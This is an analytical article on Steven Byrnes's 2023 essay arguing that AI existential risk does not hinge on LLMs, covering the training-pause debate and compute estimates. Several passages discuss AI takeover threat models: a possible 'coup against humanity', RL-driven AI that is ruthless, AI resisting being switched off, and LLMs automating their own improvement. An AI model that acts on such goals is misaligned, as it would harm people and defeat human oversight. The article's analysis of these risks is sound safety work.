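# Steven Byrnes's "AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective"

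## The April 2023 essay: its author, its definition and its argument about risk

Steven Byrnes published the essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* on April 27, 2023, on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He argues that the danger from advanced AI does not depend on whether it develops from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher in Boston, a physicist by training, who mainly studies the brain's algorithms. He wrote the essay about six weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was campaigning for a pause in the largest training runs.

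Steven Byrnes wrote the essay, though it has sometimes been wrongly attributed to Jacob Eliosoff. Eliosoff is an investor and, according to CoinDesk, manages a cryptocurrency fund. He also comments on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and has written there about charitable giving, animal welfare and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). His *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?* (2022) discusses the last two together. He has no known posts on the limits of language models. A weekly digest on the EA Forum, *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023), briefly summarized the essay under Byrnes's name.

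### Terms, categories and the definition

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that its developers first train to predict text; by 2026 the term also covers the further training and the tools they build on top. Transformative AI (TAI), the threshold Byrnes uses throughout, is AI that would radically change the world. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Developers can move towards TAI by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the method much the same. They can also find better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. A new paradigm is a kind of AI whose basic method differs from that of LLMs.

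Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce examples, as when it learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. A chess program that learns this way needs only the result of each game, not a record of good moves. In model-based RL, the system also plans with a learned model of the world, comparing where different actions would lead before it takes one. In 2023, LLM developers used RL mostly as a final training step. They later came to rely on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is RL on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The later debate also involves continual learning, which is the lasting acquisition of new knowledge and skills while a system is in use.

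Byrnes drew a diagram of six possibilities, (A) to (F), for what TAI would look like as an algorithm. Roughly, each letter is less like the LLMs of 2023 than the one before. (A) and (B) are LLMs, and (A) corresponds to the slogan "scale is all you need". (C) is a broad group, which *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* describes as AI that is similar to LLMs or involves them. The difference between (D) and (E) seems to be that systems in (D) would still use a deep neural network, the many-layered structure inside every LLM, while systems in (E) would not. Byrnes uses the human brain as an example of (E), because its networks of neurons are not "deep" in the engineer's sense and differ from artificial ones in other ways. He adds that experts disagree about whether any of these differences are important. He gives (F) negligible weight and does not discuss it.

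Byrnes defines an LLM plateau-ist as someone who thinks that (A) and (B), and usually (C), will plateau in capabilities before reaching the level of TAI. (In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" but kept the position.) In a footnote, he loosens the definition. There may be several workable routes to TAI, in which case the question is which one gets there first. A reader may therefore replace "LLMs will plateau" with the weaker claim that LLMs will at least slow down so much that another route gets there before them. Under this weaker definition, a plateau-ist can accept that LLMs would eventually reach TAI.

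Some people hold the view because they have a theory about what TAI requires and think LLMs aren't built the right way for it. Others are not very impressed by current LLMs, and extrapolate that the world will run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough. People in the second group should change their mind quickly if a new model turns out much better than the trend suggested, but those in the first can watch LLMs improve for years at things they were already good at and feel no pressure to reconsider.

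Byrnes belongs to the theoretical camp. He put "pretty low weight" on (A) and (B). He also put low weight on (C), but was nervous about ruling it out because such a broad category must include possibilities he hadn't thought of. He thought (E) was the most likely, and suspected he was the only full-time x-risk researcher who did. He withheld almost all of his reasons because, he wrote, publishing his ideas about what powerful AI requires might bring TAI sooner if they were right, and nothing would be lost by keeping them quiet if they were wrong. He did give one reason in the comments, where he said he had come to believe that an AI needs RL at its core to become dangerously capable.

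A reader commenting under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* objected that "LLM or not" runs three separate claims together:

1. The exact design of 2023 will never reach human-level general intelligence, however large developers make it.
2. A transformer, the network design inside GPT-4 and nearly every other LLM, will never get there by learning to predict text, though it might with other kinds of data or another training objective.
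3. A language model will never get there as a transformer, though it might with a different architecture or training process.

The reader added that what counts as a sensible policy depends a lot on which of these one believes. Another reader replied that they believed more or less all three.

The objection is a good one. The letters (A) to (C) do separate some of these cases, but the definition groups them together again, and the "usually" in front of (C) makes it unclear whether the second claim still applies to a transformer that has had a lot of RL. Byrnes makes this harder to settle in a footnote, where he says that model-based RL, the kind of AI whose safety he studies, could fall under (C), (D) or (E), and that it hardly matters for safety which one. So the letters sort systems mainly by how much they resemble LLMs rather than by how they learn, which is the property he cares about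 most.

### The argument about risk

In spring 2023 it was common to hear that LLMs had obvious limits and that the fear of AI was therefore silly. Byrnes wrote the essay largely out of annoyance at this inference. His case against it comes down to four steps:

1. People will build TAI eventually, by one method or another.
2. The reasons for thinking TAI dangerous do not depend on its being an LLM.
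3. Suppose that LLMs stop short of TAI.
4. Then the first TAI will be something else, probably later, and the reasons for thinking it dangerous still apply.

A limit on LLMs is thus evidence about which AI comes and when. It says very little about whether that AI will be safe.

For the first step, Byrnes offers what he calls an existence proof. Human brains run some algorithm, and computer chips will one day be able to run algorithms like it, as insightful as any person but a hundred times faster, in trillions of copies with trillions of remotely operated robot bodies. This shows that TAI is possible. It doesn't show that anyone will build it, which is a separate claim about money and ambition that he treats as obvious. For the second step, he points out that people were making the case for x-risk long before LLMs existed, and he refers readers to that older literature without restating it.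 The essay therefore removes one reason for comfort but doesn't change the size of the risk, and it cannot persuade someone who has read the older case and found it weak.

The conclusion is slightly weakened by the fact that when TAI arrives also affects the risk. Byrnes thinks safety research is making slow but steady progress, and he would much rather TAI came later than sooner. If he is right, a limit on LLMs that delayed TAI by twenty years would be good news about safety. His wording allows for this, since he denies only that a plateau-ist should have "much more confidence" of a good outcome. How much this matters depends on how long a delay one can count on, and his forecast shows that he doesn't count on a very long one.

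Byrnes admitted in the comments that TAI is a high threshold, and that an AI might fall short of it and still be able to do terrible damage. He had only recently begun to consider that LLMs, though weaker than other possible algorithms, might be strong enough to "launch a successful coup against humanity". He still thought they would not be, but he was not confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for that possibility.

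### Rao and Constantin

Byrnes named two writers who he thought had confused "AI may kill everyone" with "an LLM may kill everyone". One was the newsletter writer Venkatesh Rao. By Byrnes's account, Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* takes 7,000 words to reach the claim that a language model trained on internet data will not be a powerful agent, whereas an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes doubts that a body is necessary, but replies that if it is, people will obviously build AIs with bodies, and the discussion of x-risk should start there, where Rao stops. A LessWrong post with the same title as Rao's essay makes the same complaint, that the embodied AI appears at the end of the essay as if it were a reductio ad absurdum.

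Byrnes is right about the logic. To conclude "there is nothing to fear" from "it will need a body", Rao would have to add that nobody will ever build such a machine, or that it would not want to harm people, or that it could not. However, Byrnes's summary of Rao's essay is lopsided. Rao is mainly concerned with traits such as consciousness and intentionality, and with what he considers the philosophical nonsense people talk about them when they are afraid of AI. He allows that some philosophers use the same words sensibly, in narrower senses, and even that his own model may be a different kind of nonsense. Byrnes does not mention Rao's criticism of this talk, though it challenges the second step of his own argument.

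Byrnes's shortcut is still defensible. The case for x-risk needs an AI that can make plans and carry them out, whatever one calls its inner life, and Byrnes reads Rao as granting that an embodied AI could do this. Rao's argument was also hard to engage with. In *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a reader who wanted to connect Rao's philosophy with practical alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) found his points about alignment buried and difficult to address.

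Sarah Constantin is the better example because she conceded so much. In *Why I am not an AI doomer*, from the same month, she agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making an AI value human life is technically difficult and perhaps impossible. Byrnes says she disputed only that this would happen soon and by scaling LLMs, and that she should have picked a different title. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion, *Link Sarah Constantin Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, similarly argued that anyone who thought alignment very hard and AGI a long way off should still be very worried.

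Byrnes reports Constantin's premises accurately but leaves out how she got from them to her title. She expected AI with real agency to be more than ten years away, because she doubted that current research would give AI an adequate model of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in its basic concepts. She thought the missing advance would therefore have to come from a few dreamers willing to work for years outside the mainstream, and that it might be "remarkably tractable" to talk to them individually and persuade them not to push their ideas. If the people who could build a new paradigm are few and open to persuasion, that is a real reason to worry less about it than about scaled LLMs. Byrnes had reason to take this argument seriously, since his own essay ends by asking researchers to keep certain ideas to themselves, though he expected the appeal to gain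 little time.

Constantin later gave up this argument, writing in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the 2023 post as written and had seriously underrated the AI industry. She had assumed that working outside the prevailing paradigm was career suicide. But she then watched investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI for robots, which she had expected nobody to fund, and came to think that anyone with a halfway credible pitch for a better kind of AI would get an adequate chance to test it. Her change of mind supports the part of Byrnes's first step that he had merely asserted. But she also wrote that she had never thought seriously about what would follow once AGI existed, and did not know what she believed about it. Her concession that AGI by default kills everyone, which Byrnes found so striking, therefore had less conviction behind it than it appeared to.

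### Why scaled LLMs would worry him slightly less

Byrnes goes further than his main argument when he writes that he would be slightly less concerned about x-risk if he believed (A)-type systems were enough for TAI. On this view, a limit on LLMs is mildly bad news because it rules out one of the less frightening ways for TAI to arrive.

A commenter asked Byrnes whether there was a good chance that TAI would turn out easier to control if it lies outside (C), since its algorithm would then probably be unlike anything familiar. The commenter's point was that nobody can be confident about the control properties of an algorithm nobody has seen, not that LLMs are hard to control.

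Byrnes replied that he was comparing LLMs with brain-like AI, not with a complete mystery. More broadly, he was comparing them with model-based RL, or more broadly still with any AI that uses RL much more centrally than LLMs did. He thinks more RL generally makes things worse for safety. He does not explain the mechanism in his reply, but the standard worry is that a system that learns from reward picks up whatever earns the reward, including methods its designers never thought of and would have forbidden, whereas a system that learns by imitating people picks up human ways of doing things along with human knowledge. The essay mentions two classic problems of this kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal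 that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations.

The reply works for Byrnes because he has a definite view of what will come after LLMs. A plateau-ist who expects LLMs to run out of data, but has no opinion about what comes next, has no particular reason to expect more RL, so the commenter's point stands for them. But their uncertainty is not a reason to relax, because an unknown algorithm might be easier to control than an LLM or much harder.

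### The forecast, and a charge against safety researchers

Byrnes thought that plateau-ists could "feel pretty good" that TAI would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024. He said uncertainty should grow after that, because AI in 2023 bore little resemblance to AI ten or twenty years earlier, and another ten or twenty years would be enough time to invent, refine and scale techniques that were undeveloped or did not yet exist. TAI did not arrive in either year, but that is a weak test of the forecast, since few people on any side expected it within twenty months. Byrnes called his own forecasting record "basically nonexistent".

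In the comments, Byrnes explained why it is so hard to predict when someone will find the missing ideas. A reader had suggested that many researchers were already looking for new algorithms. Byrnes answered that insights do not appear as soon as people look for them. His example was belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes saw no good reason why someone could not have found it in 1962. The reader thought the lack of computers was reason enough, but Byrnes pointed out that the mainframes of the 1960s could have run it. He declined to discuss how fast AI would advance once someone had the missing ideas, which he called off topic. One commenter discussed it anyway, writing that deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs, had advanced quickly through a long series of small improvements, and that brain-inspired RL might do the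 same once it took off.

Another commenter described a more alarming scenario, in which LLMs do plateau but first help people build a somewhat better kind of LLM, which helps to build the next, until an automated search through millions of ideas happens to find whatever was missing. If that is right, a limit on LLMs delays TAI by much less than it seems to, because the limited systems help to find their replacement.

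Byrnes also criticized his fellow safety researchers. When asked directly, he wrote, they would often put 50% or more of their probability on TAI outside (C), but then talk and act as though all of it lay inside (A) to (C), often in (A) alone. The charitable explanation is that it makes sense to concentrate on TAI from LLMs because it would be more urgent and easier to do something about, and the uncharitable one is that people don't believe what they say they believe.

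The charitable explanation can justify a choice of research topic, but not a forecast. Someone who gives LLMs a 40% chance of becoming TAI may reasonably spend all year working on them, but their forecasts should also account for the chance that LLMs don't become TAI. Byrnes says in a footnote that people assume scaling is enough when they estimate when TAI will arrive, how much computing power it will take and how it will behave. If he is right, they are making a plain error. It is difficult to judge whether he is right, because he had done no survey, named nobody who reasoned this way, and described the whole thing as a "hot-take gestalt impression" from reading and occasional conversations at conferences.

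## The 2023 dispute over pausing large training runs

If TAI may not come from LLMs, it is less obvious that slowing LLMs down makes anyone safer. Byrnes had in mind the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

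The signatories objected to the race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models, but they did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They wanted researchers to keep making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. A lab could therefore comply fully while its staff kept looking for better methods, which was what bothered Byrnes.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he made his verdict depend on what TAI will look like. He thought a pause in training unprecedentedly large models was probably good if TAI will be an LLM (categories A and B), maybe good if it will belong to the broad LLM-like group (C), and probably counterproductive if it lies outside (C). Since he put most of his weight outside (C), he leaned against the pause. His reasoning goes like this:

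1. TAI had better come later than sooner, since safety research needs the time.
2. If TAI lies outside (C), developers are waiting for better methods. They may have to scale those methods up at some point, but not yet, and perhaps not by much.
3. Scaling and algorithmic progress trade off against each other, so labs that cannot train bigger models will make faster progress on methods.
4. A pause on scaling therefore brings TAI closer.

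The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Byrnes called a guess. He noted that at least one person who did not expect LLMs to plateau opposed the pause for a related reason. Such a reason can apply without a plateau because better methods also make LLMs stronger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three estimates of how long it takes for the computing power needed for a given performance to halve, ranging from six to eight months. At that rate, a training run of fixed size at the end of a six-month pause would be equivalent to one 1.7 to 2 times as large at the start. Rob Bensinger, who supported a pause, granted in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that an amount of computing power that is very likely safe today may be plausibly unsafe tomorrow.

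### How much computing power the brain suggests

Step 2 depends on Byrnes's bold claim that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale, "or even much much less", would be plenty for TAI. If he is right, a ban on anything bigger than GPT-4 would not cover the dangerous system.

He based this on the human brain, which he believes does less computation per second than one good graphics chip (GPU) and has less memory than a thousand of them. He had worked through the numbers three months earlier in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most about 10^14 operations a second. The graphics card in an expensive gaming PC of the time could do 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes thought 10^14 overstated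 the requirement, perhaps a hundredfold, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He compared this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such PC could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. In 2024 he corrected his estimate of how much an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him that some people memorize thousands of books, but he kept the headline figure.

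There are two problems with applying this estimate to the pause. First, Byrnes was imagining an AI about three years after people had learned how to build one, when they had had time to make it efficient, and the first version might be far less efficient. Second, he thought that if his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. But he doubted that the first such AI would need one of the world's largest computer clusters, since people do far more experimenting on small ones.

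The other difficulty is that Byrnes was estimating the computation needed to run an AI, while the signatories wanted to limit training. He touched on training only briefly. Raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain does in one year of work. At 10^14 operations a second, that comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, well within reach of a large lab in 2023. But he also cited Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had suggested that the ratio might be several hundred million for AI. A ratio of 300 million would mean about 10^30 operations, far beyond any training run of the time. Byrnes had no good explanation for the gap and thought it mattered little for regulation, since trained models would leak sooner or later. But it matters a great deal for a pause on training, because a cap at GPT-4's size would stop an AI that needs 10^30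 operations but not one that learns with as little computation as a child.

The same estimate separates Byrnes from other opponents of a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, published in September 2023, Nora Belrose argued that chips would keep improving while training was paused, with performance per dollar rising about 16-fold in ten years, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended. This argument mattered little to Byrnes, because if a gaming PC is enough, the surplus of hardware already existed in 2023. Belrose also feared that a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. That worries a plateau-ist less, because lessons from aligning bigger LLMs may not carry over to a different kind of AI. But she predicted something close to his step 3, that labs would get around a limit on size by building models with fewer parameters and using them more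 efficiently.

### A worked example

Suppose that a pause delays TAI by two years if TAI is an LLM and by half a year if it is in (C), but hastens it by one year if it is anything else. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and the effects are large for a six-month pause.

| What TAI turns out to be | Effect of the pause | Plateau-ist's weights | Weights of someone who expects LLMs to get there |
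|---|---|---|---|
| (A) or (B) | 2 years later | 10% | 60% |
| (C) | 0.5 years later | 10% | 20% |
| Outside (C) | 1 year sooner | 80% | 20% |
| **Average** | | **0.55 years sooner** | **1.1 years later** |

For the plateau-ist, the sum is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.55. For the other person, it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.1. So they can agree about what a pause would do and still want opposite policies. If the weight inside (C) is split evenly between the top two rows, the pause stops being worthwhile once someone puts more than about 56% of the weight outside (C).

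An average also treats every year of delay as equally valuable, which may be wrong. If TAI would come soonest from LLMs, a delay in that case may be worth more, because people would be least prepared.

### Whether better LLMs would speed up the search

A commenter disputed the third row of the table, arguing that LLMs will help people code, write and do research faster, and so find new algorithms sooner, whether or not LLMs themselves become TAI. By this argument, a pause would slow the search for the algorithms that replace LLMs, so a plateau-ist should regard it as neutral or good.

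Byrnes agreed that this counted for something and listed considerations on both sides. A pause might slow algorithmic progress because:

- LLM assistants for coding and research would be worse;
- researchers may be able to improve algorithms only by doing many training runs of GPT-4's size or bigger and seeing what happens;
- AI companies would make less profit and so have less to reinvest in research.

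It might speed up algorithmic progress because:

- huge training runs may be a distraction from the search for better methods;
- with the largest models frozen, more companies and a wider variety of researchers could afford to reach the cutting edge, where they would compete on the quality of their algorithms and not on size.

Byrnes thought a pause would probably lead to more algorithmic progress on balance, but he did not have "great confidence" in this. That doubt changes the result of the invented example. Suppose the plateau-ist is only 65% sure that a pause hastens TAI outside (C) by a year, and otherwise expects it to delay TAI by a year. The average effect in that row shrinks from one year sooner to 0.3 years sooner, and the overall effect of the pause is almost exactly neutral. So someone can put 80% of their probability outside (C), find Byrnes's mechanism more likely than not,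 and still have no reason to oppose the pause.

Byrnes suspected that he and the commenter differed mainly about how useful LLM assistants would be. He put them in the same category as PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard libraries for building neural networks, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He did not expect LLMs to be wildly more important than these existing aids. His comparison was fair for the assistants of April 2023 but fits those of 2026 much less well.

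The commenter replied with a more precise question, asking whether a dangerous new paradigm would come sooner from the existing effort on algorithms, amplified by better assistants, or from whatever larger effort a pause would bring about without them. The commenter leaned towards the first, guessing that plenty of people were already working quietly on algorithms and that a pause would not add many more. Faster tools also help people build even faster tools, so their effect can compound, whereas a shift of researchers from one task to another happens once. This argument seems stronger than Byrnes's if the assistants improve a lot, but weaker if they don't.

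Later evidence also supports his second bullet, though only for LLMs. Forethought, a research organization, reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that many past improvements in LLM methods helped more when developers used more computing power. A cap on computing power would have reduced the gains from these improvements. The same may not be true of an unknown method outside (C), the case where Byrnes expected the pause to backfire.

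The commenter who expected LLMs to help build their own successors before plateauing had described the process in *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*. A well-funded lab would feed every relevant paper and code repository to an LLM and have it write code for possible improvements. Automated checks would discard code that did not run, and the lab would test the rest on tiny models, then medium ones, then full-size ones. Perhaps one suggestion in a thousand would work, which the commenter thought was enough for a lab that could test millions.

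A reader pointed out that with so few good ideas, even a slightly unreliable test would pass more bad ideas than good. If the test wrongly passed 1% of the bad ideas, about ten would pass for each good one. The commenter answered that the improvements worth having would be strong enough to show up in very small models and persist in larger ones.

The commenter thought GPT-4 was very close to good enough for this, but not quite, and was betting that GPT-5 would be. If that was right, the signatories had set their limit in the best possible place, just below the model that could start the process. If GPT-4 was already good enough, a pause would have done little to prevent the process, since most of the testing would have used small models that nobody proposed to ban.

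### Whether a failed pause would discredit later ones

Byrnes thought a pause now might be practice for a more important one later, since one policy success can make the next easier. But people might instead learn to think of a pause as an overreaction to "a big nothing", which would make the next one harder. He also listed the possibility that he was wrong about LLMs as a reason to support the pause.

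The commenter who had raised the point about research tools called the worry about crying wolf a dangerous way to think about coordination. Byrnes replied that he found it incredibly stupid to blame people for preparing for something that turned out to be minor, if the preparation made sense given what they knew at the time. But he said that people do blame them, and that politicians know this. He wanted to change this, perhaps by making prediction markets more common, and to take it into account in the meantime.

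The commenter could imagine the public describing a pause in two ways. Either safety researchers were terrified of chatbots, forced everyone to stop, and found nothing frightening, or they needed time for their methods to catch up with the models, and used it. The commenter thought fair-minded people would give the second account, because alignment researchers were not claiming that GPT-4 would take over the world. The commenter also thought this account would remain credible if the pause produced interesting research. Plenty of work remained unexplored, for example in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The commenter advised stating the purpose of a pause in advance and defining what would count as success.

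This advice is sensible, but it relies on the public being fairer than Byrnes expected. It would also work less well if LLMs were going to stop short of TAI, because six months of good interpretability research on them would be a success by the commenter's standard but might still contribute little to the safety of whatever came next. The labs did not pause, so neither account was tested.

### Asking researchers not to publish

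If algorithmic progress is the problem, the obvious alternative is to slow it directly. Byrnes thought the most important step was to keep ideas and software relevant to TAI off preprint sites, the code-sharing site GitHub, the large AI conferences and other public venues. He asked researchers not to disclose such ideas, and asked their managers not to base hiring, pay and promotion on open publications. He wrote that private companies in almost every other industry, such as the rocket maker SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies do. He made an exception for some ideas whose publication would help safety more than it would hasten TAI.

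He admitted that the appeal wouldn't gain much time, "but maybe a bit", and that he had no better ideas. In a footnote, he says that many AI researchers regard an earlier TAI as a benefit, and those researchers have no motive to comply. Forethought gives another reason for pessimism, at least for LLMs: if many new methods need large amounts of computing power to be useful, attempts to limit the methods but not the computing power will probably be ineffective.

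How much time secrecy could gain also depends on how soon someone else would have the same idea. Byrnes and a reader discussed a related question, why nobody found belief propagation sooner, although neither connected it to secrecy. The reader pointed to the lack of computers. To show that people can invent an algorithm without them, Byrnes also cited the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into its component frequencies. Its modern form dates from 1965, but people had the gist of it in 1932 and 1942, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had the basic idea in 1805.

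Byrnes also gave an example from AI. Researchers had known for decades that people plan flexibly at several levels, from a broad aim down to the next small action, and had tried without much success to make AI do the same, especially with RL. It must be possible, because the brain does it. A reader suggested that a recent technique called diffusion planning might be the answer. Byrnes had no opinion on that, but said it would fit his argument well enough, because the technique was a year old, still limited to toy models, and not used to build LLMs.

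If useful ideas can lie undiscovered for decades, a researcher who keeps one quiet may delay TAI by more than "a bit". The history of the Fourier transform could also support the opposite view, since several people found the idea independently. Byrnes returned to the question in *Foom and doom 1* (June 2025), conceding that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions included wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the hands. These show that people can overlook a simple improvement for a long time. But far more people, with far more money, are looking for better AI than ever looked for a better suitcase, which reduces how much one researcher can delay TAI by keeping an idea quiet.

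## The technical reasons Byrnes gave between 2023 and early 2026

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes withheld most of his reasons for doubting LLMs because he considered them an infohazard (information that could do harm if it spread). Over the next three years he published parts of the argument, often in reply to people who disagreed with him. Readers can test only the parts he published.

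### Reinforcement learning and the brain

A reader of the 2023 essay asked Byrnes whether GPT-4 had surprised him, and he didn't quite say yes or no. He had got little useful work out of GPT-4 and used it only for copyediting. He was more struck that some of his friends, reasonable people who had spent far more time with LLMs, thought GPT was rapidly approaching the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control. His doubts came from theory, so GPT-4 itself unsurprisingly did little to change his mind.

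When Byrnes began blogging about AI safety, around the time OpenAI released GPT-2, he had no strong opinion about whether its successors could become dangerous. He then studied the brain's algorithms, which use RL much more centrally than LLMs do, and came to believe that AI would need RL to become dangerously capable. OpenAI had used some RL on GPT-4, with human raters judging its answers, but he regarded this as a finishing step that didn't count. He wrote that LLMs had succeeded largely because their developers gave up on getting RL to work well.

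The brain's intelligence relies on RL, but other kinds may not. An LLM learns from text by people who have already done the trial and error, and it may inherit the results without repeating the process. Byrnes said that the question was still open, and that RL was only one of many areas where he found LLMs deficient.

### Whether anyone could know

In July 2024 Byrnes published *Response to Dileep George*, a reply to an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience and also expected LLMs to fall short. A commenter there thought LLMs might well fall short but doubted that anyone could know yet, and asked for something to study that would settle the question. The commenter suggested that labs might soon train an LLM with 10^29 operations, about 5,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. That LLM might be clumsy and useless for many purposes, but just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within another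 year or two. It might do so inefficiently, by generating problems and solutions and training new versions of itself on them.

Byrnes replied that the question of whether LLMs will scale to AGI takes over too many conversations. He wanted to discuss the case where human researchers invent an AGI that isn't an LLM. He said many alignment researchers gave this case more than a 10% chance, which was enough to justify planning for it. He added that he stated his own view with less swagger than George or other well-known critics of LLMs, and usually ended with a shrug.

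Byrnes's reply justifies his choice of research, since that choice only requires the scenario to be reasonably likely, but it doesn't give the evidence the commenter asked for. He may have had some, but his policy prevented him from sharing it, and outsiders can't give much weight to an argument they haven't seen.

### The AI he expects instead

Byrnes was more confident in *Foom and doom 1* (June 2025), though he still allowed that he could be wrong. He wrote that LLMs would never scale to artificial superintelligence (ASI), whatever developers added to them. ASI is AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field, and "foom" is slang for a sudden leap to it. He again declined to argue for his claim about LLMs, and described what he expects to replace them.

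His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it runs a single learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units and starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body. And people with the same brain design as their ancestors on the African savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack and researchers haven't found. He expects, for example, that no LLM will ever take a company from business plan through founding to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

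Several readers thought that existing networks might already capture much of what the cortex does. One quoted Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, who wrote that machine learning had "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several newer designs match the transformer but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another reader, who had modeled the basal ganglia (deeper structures that help select actions), thought that the cortex and the transformer both build a large predictive model of the world, and that LLMs lack counterparts to the parts of the brain beneath the cortex. If so, the next kind of AI might be an LLM with some additions.

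Byrnes had partly anticipated this in the essay. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six or so layers of the cortex do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, he argued, someone could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does, and nobody has. This shows that nobody fully understands the cortex, but an LLM could still share the cortex's main principle and lack something else. The newer designs don't settle the matter either because, as another reader pointed out, they may all share a limitation of the general approach.

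### How little computing power, and how suddenly

Byrnes guessed that the new AI could learn from scratch on a single gaming GPU in "many months", with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so this means about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expected researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, and to get from a blank start to adult human level in perhaps two weeks. The two-week estimate roughly fits, since ten H100s can do about 10^16 operations a second at best and would need 23 days. The estimate for the gaming GPU fits less well, since at the 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second he had used in 2023, the same training would take more than seven years.

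A reader raised the problem of memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, a model of the same size would need 100 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores 100 gigabytes, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse. He therefore has to assume that the brain uses its synapses very inefficiently.

He thinks that once the new AI looks relevant at all, turning it into ASI will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which might mean two years or almost no time. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the equivalent figure for LLMs in the millions. He attributes the difference to imitation. An LLM easily gets human knowledge by copying it, but then has trouble going further. An AI that doesn't copy has to develop its abilities from scratch, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did when it learned board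 games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such an AI short of superhuman ability would already have stopped it well below human ability.

Critics replied that the first version of a new technology is usually poor. Byrnes thinks a gradual arrival would require an obstacle that takes years to remove but lets the AI do impressive things in the meantime, and he couldn't think of one. The inefficiency of early versions, which he left out of his 2023 estimate, might be such an obstacle. A version that needed a thousand times the computing power could be impressive and still slow to improve. He expects researchers to fix such inefficiencies while the AI is still obscure, though this is also a guess.

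Byrnes said this would happen in "probably 5 to 25 years". One reader saw no reason to expect a new paradigm within ten years if LLMs fail. Another pointed out that 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps what a brain does in a lifetime, cost only about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later, which would let many more people experiment at that scale. Still, that reader didn't think this alone could justify much more than a 25% chance within ten years.

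Byrnes considers this AI dangerous partly because it would arrive so suddenly. Tens of thousands of people or groups could train one, and he doubts that anyone would release a weaker version for safety researchers to practice on. He also expects it to be ruthless. In early 2026, he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that it would rely on RL and planning, and so would not absorb ordinary human restraint the way an AI that imitates people does. Human brains also rely on RL and planning, but Byrnes thinks their built-in rewards keep most people from being ruthless, and he is researching how those rewards work. Asked for the probability of doom, he said 90%.

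### Why copying a learner does not copy its learning

By default, LLMs lack the human ability to keep learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that to update an LLM, developers have to retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material. In March 2026, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that LLMs cannot pick up continual learning by imitation, even if they get most of their ability that way.

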